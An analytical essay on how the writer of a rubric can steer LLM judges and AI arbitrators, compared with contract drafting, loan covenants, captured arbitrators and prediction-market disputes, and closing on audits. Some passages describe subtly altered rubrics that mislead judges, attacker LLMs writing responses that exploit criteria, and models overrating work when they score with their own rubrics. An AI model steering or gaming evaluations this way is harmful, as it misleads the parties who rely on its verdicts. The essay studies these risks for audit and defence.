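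If that result holds more widely, a blatantly perverse criterion would often fail, because the judge would give the same verdict as it would have without it. Yet relaxing a safety policy changed up to 71% of verdicts in Weng and colleagues' tests. Judges may follow a rubric when it narrows or fills out an ordinary idea, but revert to their usual standards when it contradicts one. That would make a subtle slant more effective than a crude one, as well as harder to spot. This is only a guess, since these experiments used different judges and tasks, and none compared the two kinds of change directly.

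### Rubrics written by an AI

People increasingly have an LLM draft the rubric's criteria. In *Learning to Judge*, Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi (2026) asked five models to write rubrics for tasks such as chatting and summarising, and then to apply them. The models usually wrote five to seven criteria per task, most of which matched criteria written by people. Each model was fairly consistent when it applied its own rubric with and without worked examples.

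Different models given the same rubric agreed much less on specialised material than on everyday conversation. Siro and colleagues measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and values near 0 mean practically none. Agreement ranged from 0.40 to 0.81 for everyday conversation, depending on the criterion. For summaries of biomedical papers, it was below 0.2 on every criterion, including "accuracy" and "coverage". A party that drafts a technical rubric with the model that will judge the case could therefore gain an advantage by predicting the verdicts better than an opponent who read the same rubric.

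None of these models had anything to gain from the scores. Chen and colleagues describe a comparison that comes closer to self-interest. The ProfBench paper, which presents a benchmark of professional tasks, found that a model that both wrote the rubric and did the scoring overrated quality in a way that it didn't with human-written rubrics. A company that lets its own model write and apply a benchmark's rubric might benefit from this even if no one there planned it.

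Model-written rubrics can also be bad by accident. Chen and colleagues found that replacing them with human-written ones improved judges' accuracy by an average of 27% on 1,147 difficult comparisons. The model-written rubrics tended to reward format and length and to omit unstated requirements, such as the feasibility or safety of a proposed solution. In another test, carelessly generated rubrics lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 55.6% with no rubric to 42.9%. That accidental loss of almost 13 points is larger than all but one of the losses that Ding and colleagues produced on purpose with Qwen3-14B, though the comparison is rough because the tasks differ. An interested party whose AI-drafted rubric favoured it could therefore plausibly blame carelessness.

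## What happens when one party to a contract writes the terms?

The subcontractor in the conduit dispute might still lose in an ordinary court. Courts enforce the contract the parties signed, and if it says that only a signed change order counts as an order, even a neutral judge has to start from that definition. Companies were writing definitions for neutral judges long before LLMs existed, so contract law has had time to develop defences, and economists have been able to measure what a favourable definition is worth.

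The court would have more freedom than the LLM judge, because contracts leave a lot unsaid and the law fills the gaps. Many American courts excuse a missing signature if the contractor habitually gave spoken instructions and paid for the work anyway. Lawyers call this waiver. The conduit rubric lists four criteria, and waiver isn't one of them. The general contractor could exclude what may be the subcontractor's best legal argument, without mentioning waiver, by limiting the judge to those four criteria.

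Drafters also choose who settles disputes. A contract can send disputes to a court or an arbitrator, and it can even give the drafter final authority over what the terms mean.

### Ambiguous terms and clear ones

The best-known defence is contra proferentem (Latin, roughly, for "against the party putting it forward"). When a term has two reasonable meanings, the court prefers the one that is worse for the party that wrote it. The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American contract law, explains that the party choosing the words will probably protect its own interests more carefully than the other side's, and is more likely to know where the wording is uncertain. That party may even leave a term obscure on purpose and pick a meaning later.

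If the conduit contract required the general contractor to have "ordered" the work but didn't define the word, the rule would favour the subcontractor, because the superintendent's spoken instruction can reasonably be called an order. Once the contract defines "ordered" as a signed change order, the word has only one meaning and the rule no longer applies. A contractor that loses a case over an undefined word can define it in its own favour in the next version of its form.

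The rule could apply to wording like the undefined "DEI" in DOGE's rubric, described earlier, if it appeared in a contract. It probably wouldn't apply to United Behavioral Health's requirement that a patient's *acute* condition improve, because "acute" was clear enough.

Even for ambiguous terms, the rule is fairly weak. Courts usually treat it as a last resort, and commercial contracts often say that both sides drafted them jointly, to keep courts from applying it. The rule is even weaker in arbitration. In *Lamps Plus v. Varela* (2019), an employer's standard agreement didn't make clear whether employees could bring claims as a group before an arbitrator. A lower court read the agreement against the employer, but the US Supreme Court reversed. It held that federal law requires actual consent to group arbitration, and that reading an ambiguous term against its drafter doesn't establish that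 consent.

An LLM judge has presumably seen contra proferentem in its training data, but it is unclear whether it would apply the rule when the rubric doesn't mention it. A drafter who wanted to avoid that uncertainty could instruct the judge to use the narrower meaning of any ambiguous term.

### What a definition of profit is worth

Company loans are among the best places to measure the value of a definition, because lenders and borrowers redefine the key term in each agreement and researchers can compare the result with a standard version. That term is EBITDA (earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortisation), a rough measure of the cash a business generates. Many loans contain a covenant, a promise such as keeping debt below five times EBITDA. If the borrower breaks it, the lenders can renegotiate the loan or step in before the borrower's finances get worse.

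The contract usually lets the borrower add certain items back to its earnings, such as one-off costs or savings it expects to make. Suppose a company owes $320 million and its covenant limits debt to 5 times EBITDA. Its EBITDA is $50 million by the standard definition, it spent $6 million on restructuring, and it expects an acquisition to save it $9 million a year.

| How the contract defines EBITDA | EBITDA | Debt ÷ EBITDA | Covenant |
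|---|---|---|---|
| Standard definition | $50m | 6.4 | Broken |
| Add back restructuring costs | $56m | 5.7 | Broken |
| Also add expected savings | $65m | 4.9 | Kept |
| Both, capped at 25% of EBITDA before add-backs | $62.5m | 5.1 | Broken |
| Both, capped at 25% of EBITDA after add-backs | $65m | 4.9 | Kept |

The limit is 5 in every row. In general, if add-backs make up a share *a* of adjusted EBITDA, a limit of *L* on the adjusted ratio equals a limit of *L*/(1 − *a*) on the standard ratio. Here *a* is 15/65, or 23%, so the covenant allows debt of 6.5 times standard EBITDA. The last two rows show that a safeguard needs defining too, since whether the company passes under the same 25% cap depends on one word.

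The definition can also let the borrower count earnings that it has forecast itself. The research firm CreditSights grades sample clauses about expected savings, and the one it labels "Worst" lets the borrower count the increase in earnings "projected by the Company (in good faith)", including from steps the borrower only expects to take.

Faria-e-Castro, Gopalan and colleagues (2021), in *EBITDA Add-backs in Debt Contracting*, examined the definitions of EBITDA in 3,939 American loan packages made between 1995 and 2019. They counted five kinds of add-back that go beyond the standard definition, and four kinds of deduction. All but 344 packages allowed at least one kind of add-back, and about 43% allowed three or more. Deductions, which make EBITDA smaller and the covenant stricter, were rarer. Of the packages, 1,121 had none, and fewer than 2% had three or more kinds. Some of this imbalance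 may be innocent, because companies probably have one-off costs more often than one-off gains.

In 2013, US bank regulators issued guidance that limited lending to companies whose debt exceeded 6 times EBITDA. The regulators set the threshold, but the loan contracts still defined EBITDA. This is like a neutral body setting a rubric's pass mark while an interested party defines the criteria. Loans made in 2013 and 2014 had, on average, 0.26 more kinds of add-back than loans made in the previous two years.

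Faria-e-Castro and colleagues used this increase to estimate how add-backs affect loans. Each additional kind of add-back raised the chance that a borrower would fall 60 days behind on payments within three years by 4.2 percentage points, compared with an average of 1.3%. It raised the chance of default by 1.6 points, compared with an average of 1.1%. They conclude that loose definitions prevent banks from acting in time and give them less reason to monitor borrowers.

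Those estimates are probably more uncertain than they look. The method attributes the whole difference in late payment between the earlier and later loans, about one percentage point (0.26 × 4.2), to add-backs. If something else hit the later loans harder, such as the collapse in oil prices that began in 2014, its effect would be attributed to add-backs too. The researchers found little change in borrowers' characteristics at the time of lending, but this can't rule out a later shock. The evidence that add-backs increased after the guidance is stronger than the evidence for the size of the harm.

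A bank that knows an industry well may also use custom definitions to measure a company's finances more accurately, for example during a restructuring, when ordinary earnings are misleadingly low. If that were the main reason for the definitions, add-backs should roughly predict companies' later earnings.

S&P Global Ratings, a credit-rating agency, compared the adjusted EBITDA that management showed lenders with later results in large takeovers by companies with weaker credit (Honeyman, Wilkinson and Patel, 2022). For deals made in 2018, the median company fell short of its projection by 38% in 2019, before the pandemic, and by 39% in 2020. About 70% missed by at least a quarter over the two years. *EBITDA Addbacks in M&A* (Koeppel, 2026) cites more recent S&P figures showing that only 8% of companies beat management's projection in the first year.

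These figures use the EBITDA that companies present when marketing a deal, which may differ from the definition in the final contract. They also mix optimistic growth forecasts with add-backs. Still, they make it hard to believe that the adjustments mostly give a more accurate picture.

In S&P's sample of 449 deals from 2015 to 2020, add-backs averaged over 28% of adjusted EBITDA. At the 2020 average of 31%, a limit of 6 times adjusted EBITDA would equal 8.7 times EBITDA under the standard definition. Among private-equity firms with at least four deals, add-backs averaged 43% of adjusted EBITDA for the ten most aggressive firms and 19% for the ten least aggressive. Part of that gap could be because the firms buy different kinds of companies.

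The growth rate of add-backs is less clear. IR Impact's *When adjusted becomes fictional* (2026) reports, citing the data firm PitchBook, that add-backs rose from about 10% of adjusted EBITDA a decade ago to as much as 30%. S&P's sample was already at 24% in 2015, so either the two firms count different deals or the rise was smaller than reported.

S&P doesn't take the adjusted figures at face value when it rates a company. If it did, Honeyman and colleagues say, ratings would start out higher and then have to come down. Like the judge in Kamenica and Gentzkow's courtroom, the agency can discount a number because it knows who produced it. Under a covenant, the number can't be discounted this way. If the contract's definition gives $65 million, the borrower has kept its promise, even if everyone involved expects it to earn $50 million.

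Loan drafters can also weaken a rule through its exceptions. *Weak Credit Covenants*, which examined 1,240 credit agreements, found that clauses qualifying the restrictions on borrowers were as common as the restrictions. In 2017 the clothing company J.Crew used such clauses in a restructuring that moved valuable trademarks out of its lenders' reach, and loan prices across the market reacted.

### When the drafter interprets its own terms

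US benefit plans often also give the drafter authority to interpret the text. Most employee health and disability plans fall under a federal law called ERISA, which lets members sue if the plan refuses to pay. In *Firestone Tire & Rubber Co. v. Bruch* (1989), workers claimed severance pay after Firestone sold their division. Firestone funded the severance plan and, as its administrator, decided who qualified. The Supreme Court held that judges should normally decide such claims without deferring to the administrator. But if the plan gives the administrator discretion to interpret its terms or decide who is eligible, judges should overturn a decision only if the administrator abused that discretion.

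Insurers and employers responded by adding the discretionary clauses described in the ruling to their plans. A member then had to show that a refusal was unreasonable, which is much harder than showing that it was wrong. These clauses also undercut contra proferentem. Several federal appeals courts have held that the rule doesn't apply when the administrator has discretion. If a term has two reasonable meanings, the administrator can then usually choose the one that saves it money, so vague wording, normally a risk for the drafter, becomes useful to it.

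In *Metropolitan Life v. Glenn* (2008), the Supreme Court considered an insurer that both decided disability claims and paid them. MetLife had encouraged Wanda Glenn, who had a heart condition, to tell the government that she couldn't work. MetLife received most of the resulting benefits, then decided that she could do a desk job. The Court held that this dual role is a conflict of interest, which judges must weigh as one factor among several. The conflict counts for more if the insurer has a history of biased decisions, and for less if it has separated its claims staff from its finance staff.

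That gives companies a reason to keep finance staff away from individual claims. But a committee like United Behavioral Health's, where finance staff helped approve the guidelines, can affect thousands of claims with one decision.

Some states, including California and Illinois, ban discretionary clauses in insurance policies. Federal appeals courts have upheld such bans because ERISA leaves states the power to regulate insurance. The bans generally don't apply to self-funded plans, in which the employer pays for treatment itself, because ERISA stops states from treating those plans as insurers. More than half the members in the United Behavioral Health case belonged to self-funded plans.

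### Contracts that appoint an AI arbitrator

A company could write the rubric, name an AI to apply it, and put both in its standard contract. The Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 generally requires American courts to enforce agreements to arbitrate, and it doesn't mention AI.

Broyde and Mei (2024) argue in *Don't Kill the Baby!* that the Act lets parties choose an AI arbitrator. They think it doesn't matter whether an AI counts as a person, because arbitration rests on agreement, and parties who can define their own standards of fairness can decide that a machine meets them. They add that AI would make arbitration cheaper and could make it fairer to people who can't afford a long dispute. They cite Richard Posner, a federal judge who wrote in 1994 that parties may agree to almost any procedure short of trial by battle or ordeal, though he was doubtful about a panel of three monkeys.

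Broyde and Mei's argument is strongest for two companies that both want a quick answer, and weaker when one side's agreement is a formality. *Forced Robot Arbitration* (2024), by the law professor David Horton, considers what happens when companies put AI arbitrators into the standard terms they give consumers and employees. Broyde and Mei assume that both parties agree, and the law treats a click on "I accept" as agreement. A company that writes the terms could therefore use their argument to impose a judge and a rubric that the other side never considered.

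Amy Schmitz, a law professor at Ohio State University, told Bloomberg Government that courts might not enforce an award if no human signs off on it. Human sign-off would address that objection but wouldn't change who wrote the instructions.

The grounds for setting aside an award are narrow. The Act lists fraud or corruption, evident bias in the arbitrator, misconduct such as refusing to hear important evidence, and exceeding the powers the contract gives. An ordinary mistake about the facts or the law isn't a ground. Horton doubts that even an invented legal citation would be enough by itself to set an award aside.

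These grounds do not cover a slanted rubric well. The bias ground concerns the arbitrator, who may be impartial here. An arbitrator stays within its powers by applying the contract's definition of "ordered" and is more likely to exceed them by ignoring that definition to reach a fairer result. The subcontractor might do better to argue that excluding her emails amounted to refusing important evidence, but the contractor would answer that she had agreed to the list of sources.

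She would probably also have to go to a state court. A federal court dismissed *LaPaglia v. Valve* partly because the claim didn't meet the $75,000 minimum for that type of case, and her $18,000 claim wouldn't either.

An objection made before the arbitration is more likely to succeed, because courts can refuse to enforce an arbitration agreement on grounds that apply to any contract, such as extreme unfairness. In *Hooters v. Phillips* (1999), a restaurant chain had written its own rules for arbitrating employees' claims. The rules required employees to disclose their witnesses but didn't require the company to disclose its own, and they let the company change the rules at any time. A federal appeals court held that Hooters had broken its promise to provide arbitration by writing such one-sided rules.

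A two-point change in a pass mark, though, is less blatant than Hooters' rules were. A contract can also have the arbitrator decide whether the arbitration agreement is fair. In *Rent-A-Center v. Jackson* (2010), the Supreme Court enforced such a clause because the employee had challenged the agreement as a whole and not that clause specifically. An AI arbitrator could therefore end up deciding whether its own appointment was fair, under instructions from the company that appointed it.

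Legislators and courts began to respond in 2026, mostly by considering how much of a decision an AI may make. On 29 January the California Senate passed a bill that would bar arbitrators from delegating decisions to generative AI. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) listed attorneys among the groups covered by bills awaiting the governor's signature in September. He signed a set of AI laws on 30 September (Governor of California, *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger*, 2026), including limits on AI in the practice of law, according to Law360's *Newsom Signs New AI Worker Protections, Atty Limits*. That headline mentions attorneys but not arbitrators, so it is unclear whether the ban the Senate approved in January became law.

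Horton told Bloomberg that federal law might override a complete state ban on AI in arbitration, because the Supreme Court doesn't let state policy interfere with arbitration's fundamental attributes. States that ban discretionary clauses can rely on ERISA's exception for insurance regulation, but the Federal Arbitration Act has no comparable exception for states that want to regulate arbitrators.

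A Canadian decision, which Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* describes as apparently novel, set aside an award because the arbitrator had relied too heavily on AI. The article also raises the problem of detecting such reliance without an obvious sign like an invented citation. Neither the Canadian ruling nor the California bill deals directly with who writes the instructions. A human arbitrator who faithfully applied the conduit rubric without AI would satisfy both and still award the subcontractor nothing.

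### Does competition discipline drafters?

Defenders of standard contracts often reply that harsh terms cost the drafter money. Suppose one job in 20 produces a valid $18,000 claim that rests on a spoken order. If the contractor defines "ordered" to require a signed order, the definition costs a subcontractor an average of $900 per job. If subcontractors know this, they will add $900 to their bids, and the contractor will gain nothing from refusing these claims. The contractor would keep the clause only if signed orders were worth more than $900 a job to it, for example because they prevent invented claims.

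This depends on the subcontractors noticing the definition. A subcontractor who reads it and adds $900 to the bid may lose the job to one who hasn't. In that case, the contractor hires mainly subcontractors who underestimate what the clause will cost them, and keeps most of the $900.

Large lenders do read the terms, and they sometimes get them changed. In March 2026 the chemicals company Arclin was raising money for a $1.4 billion deal. According to CreditSights (2026), it had to cap its EBITDA adjustments at 25%, add several protections for lenders, and sell the loan at 92 cents on the dollar instead of 98. Winning both better terms and a better price suggests that the lenders had the stronger bargaining position that month. The case was unusual, though. CreditSights scores how far loan documents favour the borrower, and Arclin's score moved by 0.7 between the first draft and the final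 one. The average change in March was 0.19, the highest in 25 months. Most first drafts therefore seem to survive largely intact, although borrowers may write them with the lenders' likely objections in mind.

Bargaining also does little for people who take no part in it. Faria-e-Castro and colleagues found that borrowers didn't pay higher interest for the looser definitions that followed the 2013 guidance, though they would have if competition worked as its defenders describe. The bank that arranges a large loan usually shares it with other lenders and can sell its own part later. Each extra kind of add-back made the arranging bank 5.8 percentage points more likely to reduce its share within a year. A bank that plans to sell has less reason to fight over a definition. Faria-e-Castro and colleagues also cite Badawi and de Fontenay (2019), whose work suggests that some banks wanted these definitions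 because they make a borrower's debts harder to see.

Consumers are in a worse position than any of these lenders, since few read the terms. A handful of careful readers could protect everybody else if the company couldn't tell them apart and would lose too much business by driving them away. But the company may disclose in the contract only that an AI arbitrator will decide disputes, and the rubric may stay on the provider's computers, so even a careful reader can't work out what the rubric would cost her. She may have only one dispute with the company in her life, while the company has thousands and can calculate from its past cases how much each word of the rubric saves.

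## What happens when a party picks or pays the referee?

Referee capture occurs when a nominally neutral decision-maker comes to favour whoever selects, pays or rehires them. It can happen without bribes if referees who rule a certain way get more work. A company that has been through thousands of disputes also knows more about the referees than its customers do.

### Striking names from a list

American investors who open a brokerage account almost always agree to arbitrate any dispute. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates brokerage firms, runs the arbitrations. For each seat on a panel, a computer randomly draws a list of names, usually ten. The investor and the firm each strike some names and rank the rest, and the person with the best combined ranking gets the seat. FINRA pays arbitrators only for the cases they hear, at about $300 per hearing.

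If both sides knew the arbitrators equally well, each would strike those who favour the other, and someone in the middle would be chosen. Egan, Matvos and Seru (2025) tested this in *Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers*, using 4,699 disputes between consumers and financial advisers from 1998 to 2019.

They first measured each arbitrator's leaning. They took the award as a share of the amount claimed and used a regression to separate the effects of the case, the place, the year and the arbitrator. The case details included the type of allegation and financial product, the size of the claim and the adviser's record. An arbitrator's leaning is how much more or less she awards than her colleagues would in similar cases at the same place and time. This measure is relative, so it can't show whether arbitrators as a group award too little.

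Case characteristics explained 19% of the variation in awards, and adding the arbitrators' identities raised this to 55%. About half of that increase is probably spurious. When the researchers randomly shuffled the arbitrators among the cases, the figure still rose to 37%, because with so many arbitrators some will fit the awards by chance. They therefore shrank their estimates to allow for noise, and found that an arbitrator one standard deviation friendlier to the industry awards 14 percentage points less of the amount claimed, or $33,600 less on the median claim of $240,000.

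For 536 of the cases, the researchers also knew who all the arbitrators on the lists were. Those who made below-average awards were about 50% more likely to be selected than those who made above-average ones. Differences between cases can't easily explain this, because the comparison is among arbitrators on the same randomly drawn lists.

Other results suggest that firms get more favourable arbitrators because they know more about the candidates. Consumers who hired a lawyer specialising in such cases got arbitrators whose awards ran about 8 points higher than those of the arbitrators that self-represented consumers got. Strikes were unlimited until 2007, when FINRA limited each side to four per list, and the firms' advantage fell by more than half. Brokerage firms reportedly keep internal rankings of arbitrators. A consumer could build her own from the past cases that FINRA lists for each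 candidate, but she would have to repeat much of the study.

### How arbitrators respond

Arbitrators can also change how they rule in order to get picked. In Egan and colleagues' model, each arbitrator has an award *b* that she thinks fair, and chooses the award *a* that she will actually make. Her expected payoff is:

*P*(*a*) × (*fee* − *θ*|*a* − *b*|)

Here *P*(*a*) is her chance of selection, and *θ* measures how much she minds departing from what she thinks is fair. In this model, firms strike the arbitrators who make the highest awards, while consumers know nothing about the arbitrators and strike at random. A lower award therefore improves an arbitrator's chance of earning the fee. If arbitrators cared only about money, each would undercut the others until they all made the lowest award possible.

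The researchers chose *θ* so that the model reproduced the roughly 5-point rise in awards that followed the 2007 limit on strikes. At that value, an arbitrator would take one point off an award for an extra $100 of income. Her fee is about $1,200 per case, so she would never go more than 12 points below the award she thinks fair.

The average award in the data is 53% of the amount claimed. The model implies that it would be 61% if neither side had a say in choosing the arbitrator. The 8-point difference comes to about $60,000 on the average claim, which is pulled up by a few very large claims, and about $19,000 on the median claim. Roughly 60% of the difference arises because firms choose better from the list than investors do, and 40% because arbitrators lower their awards to get chosen. A well-advised investor can avoid the loss from choosing badly, but not the loss from lower awards, because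 arbitrators have already lowered them in response to the investors who aren't well advised.

The model also gives estimates for changes to the system, some of which regulators had considered as ways to help consumers:

| Change | Effect on the average award |
|---|---|
| Neither side has a say in the choice | +8 points |
| 15 names on each list instead of 10 | +3.7 points |
| Pay arbitrators 25% less | about +1 point |
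| 15 names and six strikes | −0.7 points |
| Six strikes instead of four | −6 points |
| Pay arbitrators twice as much | −6 points |

Higher pay may not make arbitrators more independent. In the model, it gives them more reason to please firms when only the firms are well informed, though it would bring awards closer to the middle if both sides were well informed.

The evidence that firms get friendlier arbitrators comes directly from the data, but the $60,000 and the figures in the table depend on the model, which treats each arbitrator's own view as the fair result. About 40% of the arbitrators had worked in the securities industry. If the arbitrators' views already lean towards firms, the true cost to consumers is higher than the estimate.

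### The National Arbitration Forum

Companies that administer arbitrations compete for work too. The National Arbitration Forum, a for-profit company in Minnesota, handled about 214,000 claims over consumer debts in 2006. Lenders brought many of them under credit card contracts that required arbitration and often named the Forum. In July 2009, Minnesota's attorney general sued it for consumer fraud, deceptive trade practices and false advertising.

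According to the Minnesota Attorney General's *Complaint*, a group of New York hedge funds had invested $42 million in the Forum and controlled a large debt collection agency. That agency had taken over the collection business of law firms that filed nearly 60% of the Forum's claims in 2006. Meanwhile, the Forum told the public it had no relationship with any party. In one presentation, it told a financial company, "You have all the leverage". It also employed a "Vice President of Clause Placement" and paid sales staff partly by commission for getting companies to name the Forum in their contracts.

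The Forum earned its income from creditors' claims, yet it also wrote the procedural code for its arbitrations and chose the arbitrator unless the parties agreed on one. It supplied companies with sample contract clauses, and in at least one instance its staff drafted the form that a debt collection law firm would use to file claims.

Paul Bland, a consumer lawyer and longstanding critic of the Forum, told Congress in *'Arbitration' or 'Arbitrary'* (Bland, 2009) about an arbitrator who ruled against a credit card company. The arbitrator, Harvard law professor Elizabeth Bartholet, awarded a consumer $48,000. After the company objected to her, the Forum removed her from 11 other cases involving the company and told the parties that she had a scheduling conflict.

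Bland also cited a newspaper's analysis of one year of cases. The Forum's ten busiest arbitrators, who decided nearly three-fifths of the cases, ruled for the consumer 1.6% of the time. Arbitrators with three or fewer cases did so 38% of the time. The gap is suggestive, but the busiest arbitrators may have handled large batches of claims that nobody contested, which creditors nearly always win.

Win rates in debt cases are hard to interpret. American Banker's *Minnesota Files Lawsuit Against Arbitration Company* reported the reply that lenders win 93.8% of debt cases in arbitration and over 96% in court. Most people facing a credit card claim probably do owe money, and many never respond. But the comparison doesn't show that the Forum was fair, because creditors may have taken weaker claims there than they would have taken to court. Bland said that companies that buy old debts often lack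 the documents a court would require. Bartholet's removal is better evidence of capture than these percentages, although it concerns only one arbitrator.

No court ruled on the allegations. According to the law firm Boies Schiller Flexner, the case ended within three days, when the Forum admitted no liability but agreed to stop accepting new consumer cases within a week. In the Star Tribune's *In major settlement, St. Louis Park company agrees to stop handling consumer arbitration disputes* (2009), the company said that the attorney general hadn't alleged any unfairness in the proceedings, and that the arbitrators' independence made the proceedings fair. A company selling AI adjudication could say the same of its model, perhaps with more justification, but that wouldn't answer a complaint about the instructions the model follows.

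### When bond issuers began to pay for ratings

Credit ratings provide a cleaner test, because one agency changed who paid it while its main rival did not. Until July 1974, investors paid Standard & Poor's (S&P) to rate corporate bonds. S&P then began charging the companies that issued the bonds, as Moody's had done since 1970.

*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. Before S&P's switch, Moody's gave higher ratings than S&P did. Afterwards S&P's ratings rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average, and the difference disappeared. The rise lowered the interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points, which saved an issuer about $51,000 a year at the time.

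A general improvement in companies' finances can't explain the rise in S&P's ratings, because it would have raised Moody's ratings of the same bonds as well. Better information might explain it. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*, another study of the switch, points out that companies may share more private information with an agency they pay. But that should have lowered some ratings and raised others, unless companies passed on mainly good news. Jiang and colleagues also found that ratings rose only for bonds that probably brought S&P higher fees, or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating. Pressure from paying customers explains this pattern more easily than better information does.

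The effect was fairly small, presumably because S&P also needed investors to trust it. If it had given every bond the top rating, investors would have ignored its ratings and issuers would have had no reason to buy them. The study shows only what happens when clients start paying, whereas an experiment in Gujarat, India, stopped factories from choosing and paying their own pollution auditors.

### Referees with money on the result

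Some referees can profit from the verdict. Holders of UMA tokens, for example, can vote on Polymarket disputes they have bet on. Holders with more tokens have more votes, and the system relies on them having a financial interest in honest rulings. A holder who helps push through an absurd result may damage confidence in UMA and reduce the value of her own tokens.

That protection weakens as the bets get larger. Suppose a holder has $1 million in tokens and enough votes to swing the result, and a plainly wrong ruling would cut the tokens' value by 10%. The ruling would cost her $100,000, so she would profit from it if she stood to win more than that on the bet.

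In 2025 traders put more than $200 million into a market on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit between 22 May and 30 June. He attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. The BBC and other news organisations called it a suit, but some traders argued that it didn't count without a tie or a matching jacket and trousers. Users proposed both answers and challenged both, and holders of UMA's token settled on "no". Traders complained that a few large holders had too much control. UMA's co-founder, Hart Lambur, denied that anyone had manipulated the vote.

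The result doesn't prove that bets influenced the voting, since people with no money at stake could have disagreed about the jacket. But an ambiguous term makes a conflict of interest hard to detect, because a holder who had bet on "no" could vote that way without looking dishonest.

In June 2026, a $345 million market on a peace deal with Iran was stuck over whether an interim agreement counted as "permanent", according to *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026). A month later, *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026) reported on a lawsuit alleging that the way Polymarket settles markets can be manipulated.

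Traditional finance has a similar arrangement for credit default swaps, contracts that pay out if a company or country defaults on its debt. It can be unclear whether an event counts as a default, so committees of major market participants vote on it. Critics have accused these committees of secrecy, potential conflicts of interest and inconsistent rulings, according to Andrew Hall's article for a16z crypto, an investor in the cryptocurrency industry.

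One argument for letting interested parties decide is that the people who understand the contracts best often trade them. Their interests may also partly cancel out if some committee members would gain from a payout and others would lose. That wouldn't help if most of the committee had bet the same way.

### LLMs on disputed Polymarket markets

Hall argues that an LLM would be more neutral than token holders because it has no money at stake. In April 2026, *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* tested whether LLMs could take over the voters' job, using 259 disputed markets that had since been settled. The researchers told five models to follow Polymarket's rules and to search only for information available before the final decision. Each model answered three times, and the researchers took the majority answer.

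DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with the official result in 89.6% of markets, Qwen Max in 89.2% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 88.0%. GPT-4o agreed in 78.4%, and a version of it built for web search in 71.4%. Qwen Max gave the same answer all three times in 96% of markets, so its verdicts depended little on chance.

These figures measure agreement with the token holders, not accuracy. If the holders had wrongly voted for their own bets in ten markets, a perfect judge would have disagreed with them in all ten and scored lower than a model that was good at predicting their votes. The models could also have picked up clues from news about the disputes or from market prices. The researchers didn't report how well a fixed answer, such as "no" every time, would have done.

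A more informative test would ask people with no money at stake to judge the 27 markets in which DeepSeek disagreed with the official result. If they mostly sided with the model, that would be evidence against the voters. The test would still address only who applies the rules, since Polymarket wrote them and every model received the same ones.

### What carries over to an LLM judge

None of this research tested an LLM judge under commercial pressure, so what follows is inference from the evidence on human referees. Unlike a human arbitrator, an LLM judge has no career to protect and earns no fees, so it has no reason to lower an award to get another case. Arbitrators who heard about Bartholet's removal might have become more cautious about ruling against creditors, but an LLM judge wouldn't unless someone retrained it or changed its instructions.

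Consumers may gain less than one would expect if arbitrators stop caring about future work but firms can still strike names. In a model by Egan and colleagues, this change raised the average award by only about 1 point, compared with 8 points when neither side had any say in the choice. This is presumably because arbitrators who follow their own views differ more from one another, which makes choosing among them more valuable. Similarly, replacing a judge who wants future work with one who doesn't would do little for the customer if the company still chooses the judge.

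Choosing a favorable referee is also easier with LLMs. A brokerage firm has to estimate an arbitrator's leaning from a handful of past awards, whereas a company can run each candidate combination of model and rubric on thousands of its old disputes. Suppose it tries ten, and their average awards follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points. The lowest of the ten will typically be almost 8 points below the average. A company that writes its own standard contract can then name that combination, and the customer can't reject any of the ten.

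The people who write the rubric, pick the model and sell the service would still have an incentive to please whoever brings the work. A business that sold AI adjudication to lenders would be in much the same position as the Forum, because its income would depend on lenders naming it in their contracts. It might slant its rubric on purpose. Even if every seller wrote its rubric in good faith, lenders would tend to renew with the ones whose verdicts they liked, and those rubrics would end up deciding most cases. S&P had to keep the trust of investors, who could ignore its ratings, but a borrower can't ignore the verdict of an adjudicator named in the contract.

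The American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator avoids some of this because both sides must consent to its use and neither chooses the human arbitrator. Egan and colleagues' estimates suggest that taking this choice away from the parties should help the less informed one. The human arbitrators still depend on the association for work. There is no evidence that the association prefers arbitrators who sign the AI's drafts quickly, but if it came to do so, arbitrators would have a reason not to change the drafts.

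A slanted rubric would also affect people more uniformly than a slanted roster does. FINRA's arbitrators differ widely, so some investors get a sympathetic one even though firms have the advantage. If a company's only adjudicator is an LLM with a rubric that takes 8 points off the average award, no customer can draw a more generous judge. The company could introduce that rubric for every open case on the same day, while the Forum had to replace its arbitrators one at a time. The company could correct a bad rubric just as quickly, but it would have little reason to while the rubric was saving it money.

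## Can an audit detect a steered rubric?

A company whose rubric saves it money has little reason to check it for bias, so somebody else usually has to. An auditor can read the rubric, test the verdicts it produces, or investigate how the author wrote it.

### Reading the text

Reading the rubric is the easiest test. It reveals vague terms, contradictions and openly one-sided rules, like the Hooters rules that made only employees disclose their witnesses. It works much less well on rules that each look sensible on their own. In experiments by Ding and colleagues, reviewers tended to prefer the altered rubrics, which misled the judge, to the originals.

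LLMs can do some of the reading. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework from Amazon for auditing rubrics. Three LLMs check whether each criterion measures a single thing, has consistent scoring conditions, can be assessed from the record, describes high and low scores concretely, and makes clear when it applies. The general contractor's definition of "ordered" would probably pass all five checks, since a signed change order is very concrete evidence. A fairer rule, such as whether the contractor had in substance approved the work, might do worse.

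PReMISE also measures whether different judges agree when they use the rubric, whether it helps them predict which answers people prefer, and how easily someone can exploit it. To test exploitability, an attacker LLM writes responses meant to score well on a criterion while defeating its purpose. Another LLM, which isn't shown the attacker's strategy or the score, decides whether the high-scoring responses are exploits. The share of attacks that succeed is the "verified fool rate".

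Roy and colleagues compared rubrics from six methods, and no method was best on every measure. Agreement between judges was a poor guide to how exploitable a rubric was. The method with the second-highest agreement (0.56, where 1 is perfect) had the highest fool rate, at 52%.

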